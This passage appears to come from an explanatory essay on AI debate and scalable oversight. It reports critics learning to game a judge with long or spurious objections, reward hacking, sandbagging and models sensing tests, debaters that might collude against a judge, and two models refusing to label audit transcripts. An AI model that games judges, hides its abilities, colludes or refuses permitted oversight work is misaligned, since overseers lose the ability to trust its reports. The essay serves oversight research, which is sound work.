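Without the critic, selection favours the wrong solution. With it, selection favours the one that survives the attack.

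On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting against the judge alone raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, and a rebuttal round raised accuracy further. On grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, selecting against the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points, and a rebuttal round still helped. On formal proofs in the language Lean, adding a critic reduced the damage from selection, but adding rebuttals lowered accuracy while raising the win rate.

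The gains could come from the extra text, which gives the models more room to reason, rather than from the criticism. To test this, Arcadia Alignment let the proposer think for as many extra tokens as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on the programming problems and grid puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the Lean proofs.

Selecting stronger critiques made no detectable difference, so an ordinary prompted critic did about as well as an optimised one. With so few questions, the study could have missed a small effect. The critics also could not reason privately before responding. They often raised several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them.

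### Training against a debate

Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained a model directly on debates. The model played both Alice, who solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to monitor the training, not to set the rewards.

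Without Bob, the critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to the truth. With Bob, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without it and training on the correct answers: (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6).

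The stability matters more than the two extra points because, without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and stop training there. However, the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning can also delay reward hacking, so it may explain some of the stability.

The critic also learned to fool the judge unless the researchers restrained it. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but also cut off explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will learn to exploit the judge by default. They cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned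 to win with spurious objections. They attribute the difference partly to that study's easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training.

Weakening the judge made the hacking start sooner, but giving Alice a rebuttal compensated for this. Rebuttals had made no difference to the verdicts in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, which did not optimise the answers. Later rounds may be worth adding only when one side has learned to exploit the judge.

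### Would this work for much stronger models?

In these experiments, the gap between judge and debater was small compared with the one people would face in overseeing a system far more intelligent than any person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that building such a system would be disastrous, debated this problem with Geoffrey Irving at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. Irving was the first author of the 2018 debate proposal and is now chief scientist at the organisation Resolution. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by saying that superalignment, meaning the alignment of AI much more capable than people, is probably beyond current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed.

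Each had made the underlying arguments in earlier work. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that human raters make systematic, predictable errors, and that a system trained on their approval learns those errors. If people can't tell a good plan from a bad one that looks good, their approval can't train a system to prefer the good one.

According to the theory of debate, the judge doesn't need to evaluate the whole plan. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. The honest debater points to the half that contains it, then to the quarter, and so on. After ten rounds, one step remains and the judge checks only that. In the idealised mathematics of the 2018 paper, two perfect debaters can settle far harder questions this way than the judge could by checking a single argument.

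This fails if the honest debater can't find the false step either. A dishonest debater could make an obfuscated argument, which the opponent knows must be wrong because its conclusion is false, but whose error is too well hidden to find. In the example, an honest debater that has to guess at every round reaches the false step once in about 1,000 attempts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a form of debate intended to reduce this danger, in which the second player estimates how likely each step is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. It requires, among other things, that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Irving has acknowledged that experiments since the original proposal have been too weak to detect the problem. The tests on code provide little evidence about it, because a critic there can often expose a flaw with one short example.

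Yudkowsky's second argument is that setting AIs against each other stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate. Two debaters that both prefer to mislead the judge could agree to leave each other's false claims alone. Debate's rewards are meant to prevent this, because a critic that lets a false claim pass gives up a win. But this works only if training has produced models that pursue those rewards. Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the model to behave in a misaligned way at the start of training. Accuracy still increased, and it did so more with debate than with the judge alone. However, this is weak evidence about the case that worries Yudkowsky, because an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

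The available evidence does not settle the question. Elasky and colleagues cite a study by Engels and colleagues (2025) of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the stronger model it oversaw. But success fell in all four games as that gap widened. Elasky and colleagues also describe a proposed safety case for debate, which requires several assumptions besides an accurate judge, including that training converges and that the models explore enough alternatives to find better arguments.

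Although he disagrees with Yudkowsky, Irving thinks AI companies have little evidence that their plans for alignment, while plausible, will scale to superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that the right time to slow down had already passed. Christiano, another author of the 2018 proposal, is similarly guarded. According to Patel's (2026) summary of his view in *Paul Christiano*, better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

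### Critics that hold back

AI criticism depends on the critic making an effort. If a critic might be holding back, a short list of objections could mean that the work is good or that the critic stopped looking, and a supervisor who can't check the work can't tell which. An open refusal would do less harm, because the supervisor would know that the review was missing.

People can test a critic's effort by planting known flaws in some of the work and counting how many it reports. The test works only if the critic treats the planted cases like any others, and models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested. That suspicion may not change a model's behavior, but it makes the results a less certain guide to its ordinary work.

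### More transcripts than anyone can read

People may also need AI overseers because there is too much to read. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). METR's small team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000.

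METR warned that these agents were often unreliable, that they might have made errors nobody caught, and that its methods offered no protection if the agents were deceptive. One of the models doing the analysis, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, also tended to accept an agent's own view of events without questioning it. This problem differs from the errors that models share before they see any work, because the critic may pick up the mistake from the transcript.

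Hall and Thompson then measured how well several models, acting as auditors, detect misbehaviour in transcripts that people had already labelled. When the threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking. Every auditor recognised one case in which the agent had written in its reasoning that the scorer would now accept any submission. Such cases might be harder to spot if agents wrote down less of their reasoning. The best auditors also caught about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from agents that researchers had instructed to underperform, so unprompted cases may be harder or easier to catch. Two further models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts.

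Even those rates leave people with a lot of work when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. The auditor catches 80 of them and also flags 495 innocent transcripts (5% of 9,900), so only 14% of its flags are right and 20 cases go unnoticed. The same auditor is much better at estimating how common the problem is. It flags 5.75% of all transcripts, and correcting for its known error rates gives

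(5.75% − 5%) ÷ (80% − 5%) = 1%,

which is the true share. Hall and Thompson reach the same practical conclusion, that AI auditors are useful for measuring how much misbehaviour there is and unsuitable where missing a single case would be serious. The correction also assumes that the error rates measured on labelled transcripts still hold on new ones, which they may not if agents have since trained against a similar auditor.

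Training better overseers requires examples with reliable answers, which are missing for work people cannot check. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* proposes to create them by running experiments on a model and training the overseer to predict the results. For instance, a program could give a model the same kind of task with and without a label marking it as a safety test, and measure whether the quality of its work drops. Running the program produces the answer, so no person has to supply it. But in that example another language model rates the quality, so the overseer would learn to predict that model's ratings, including its mistakes.
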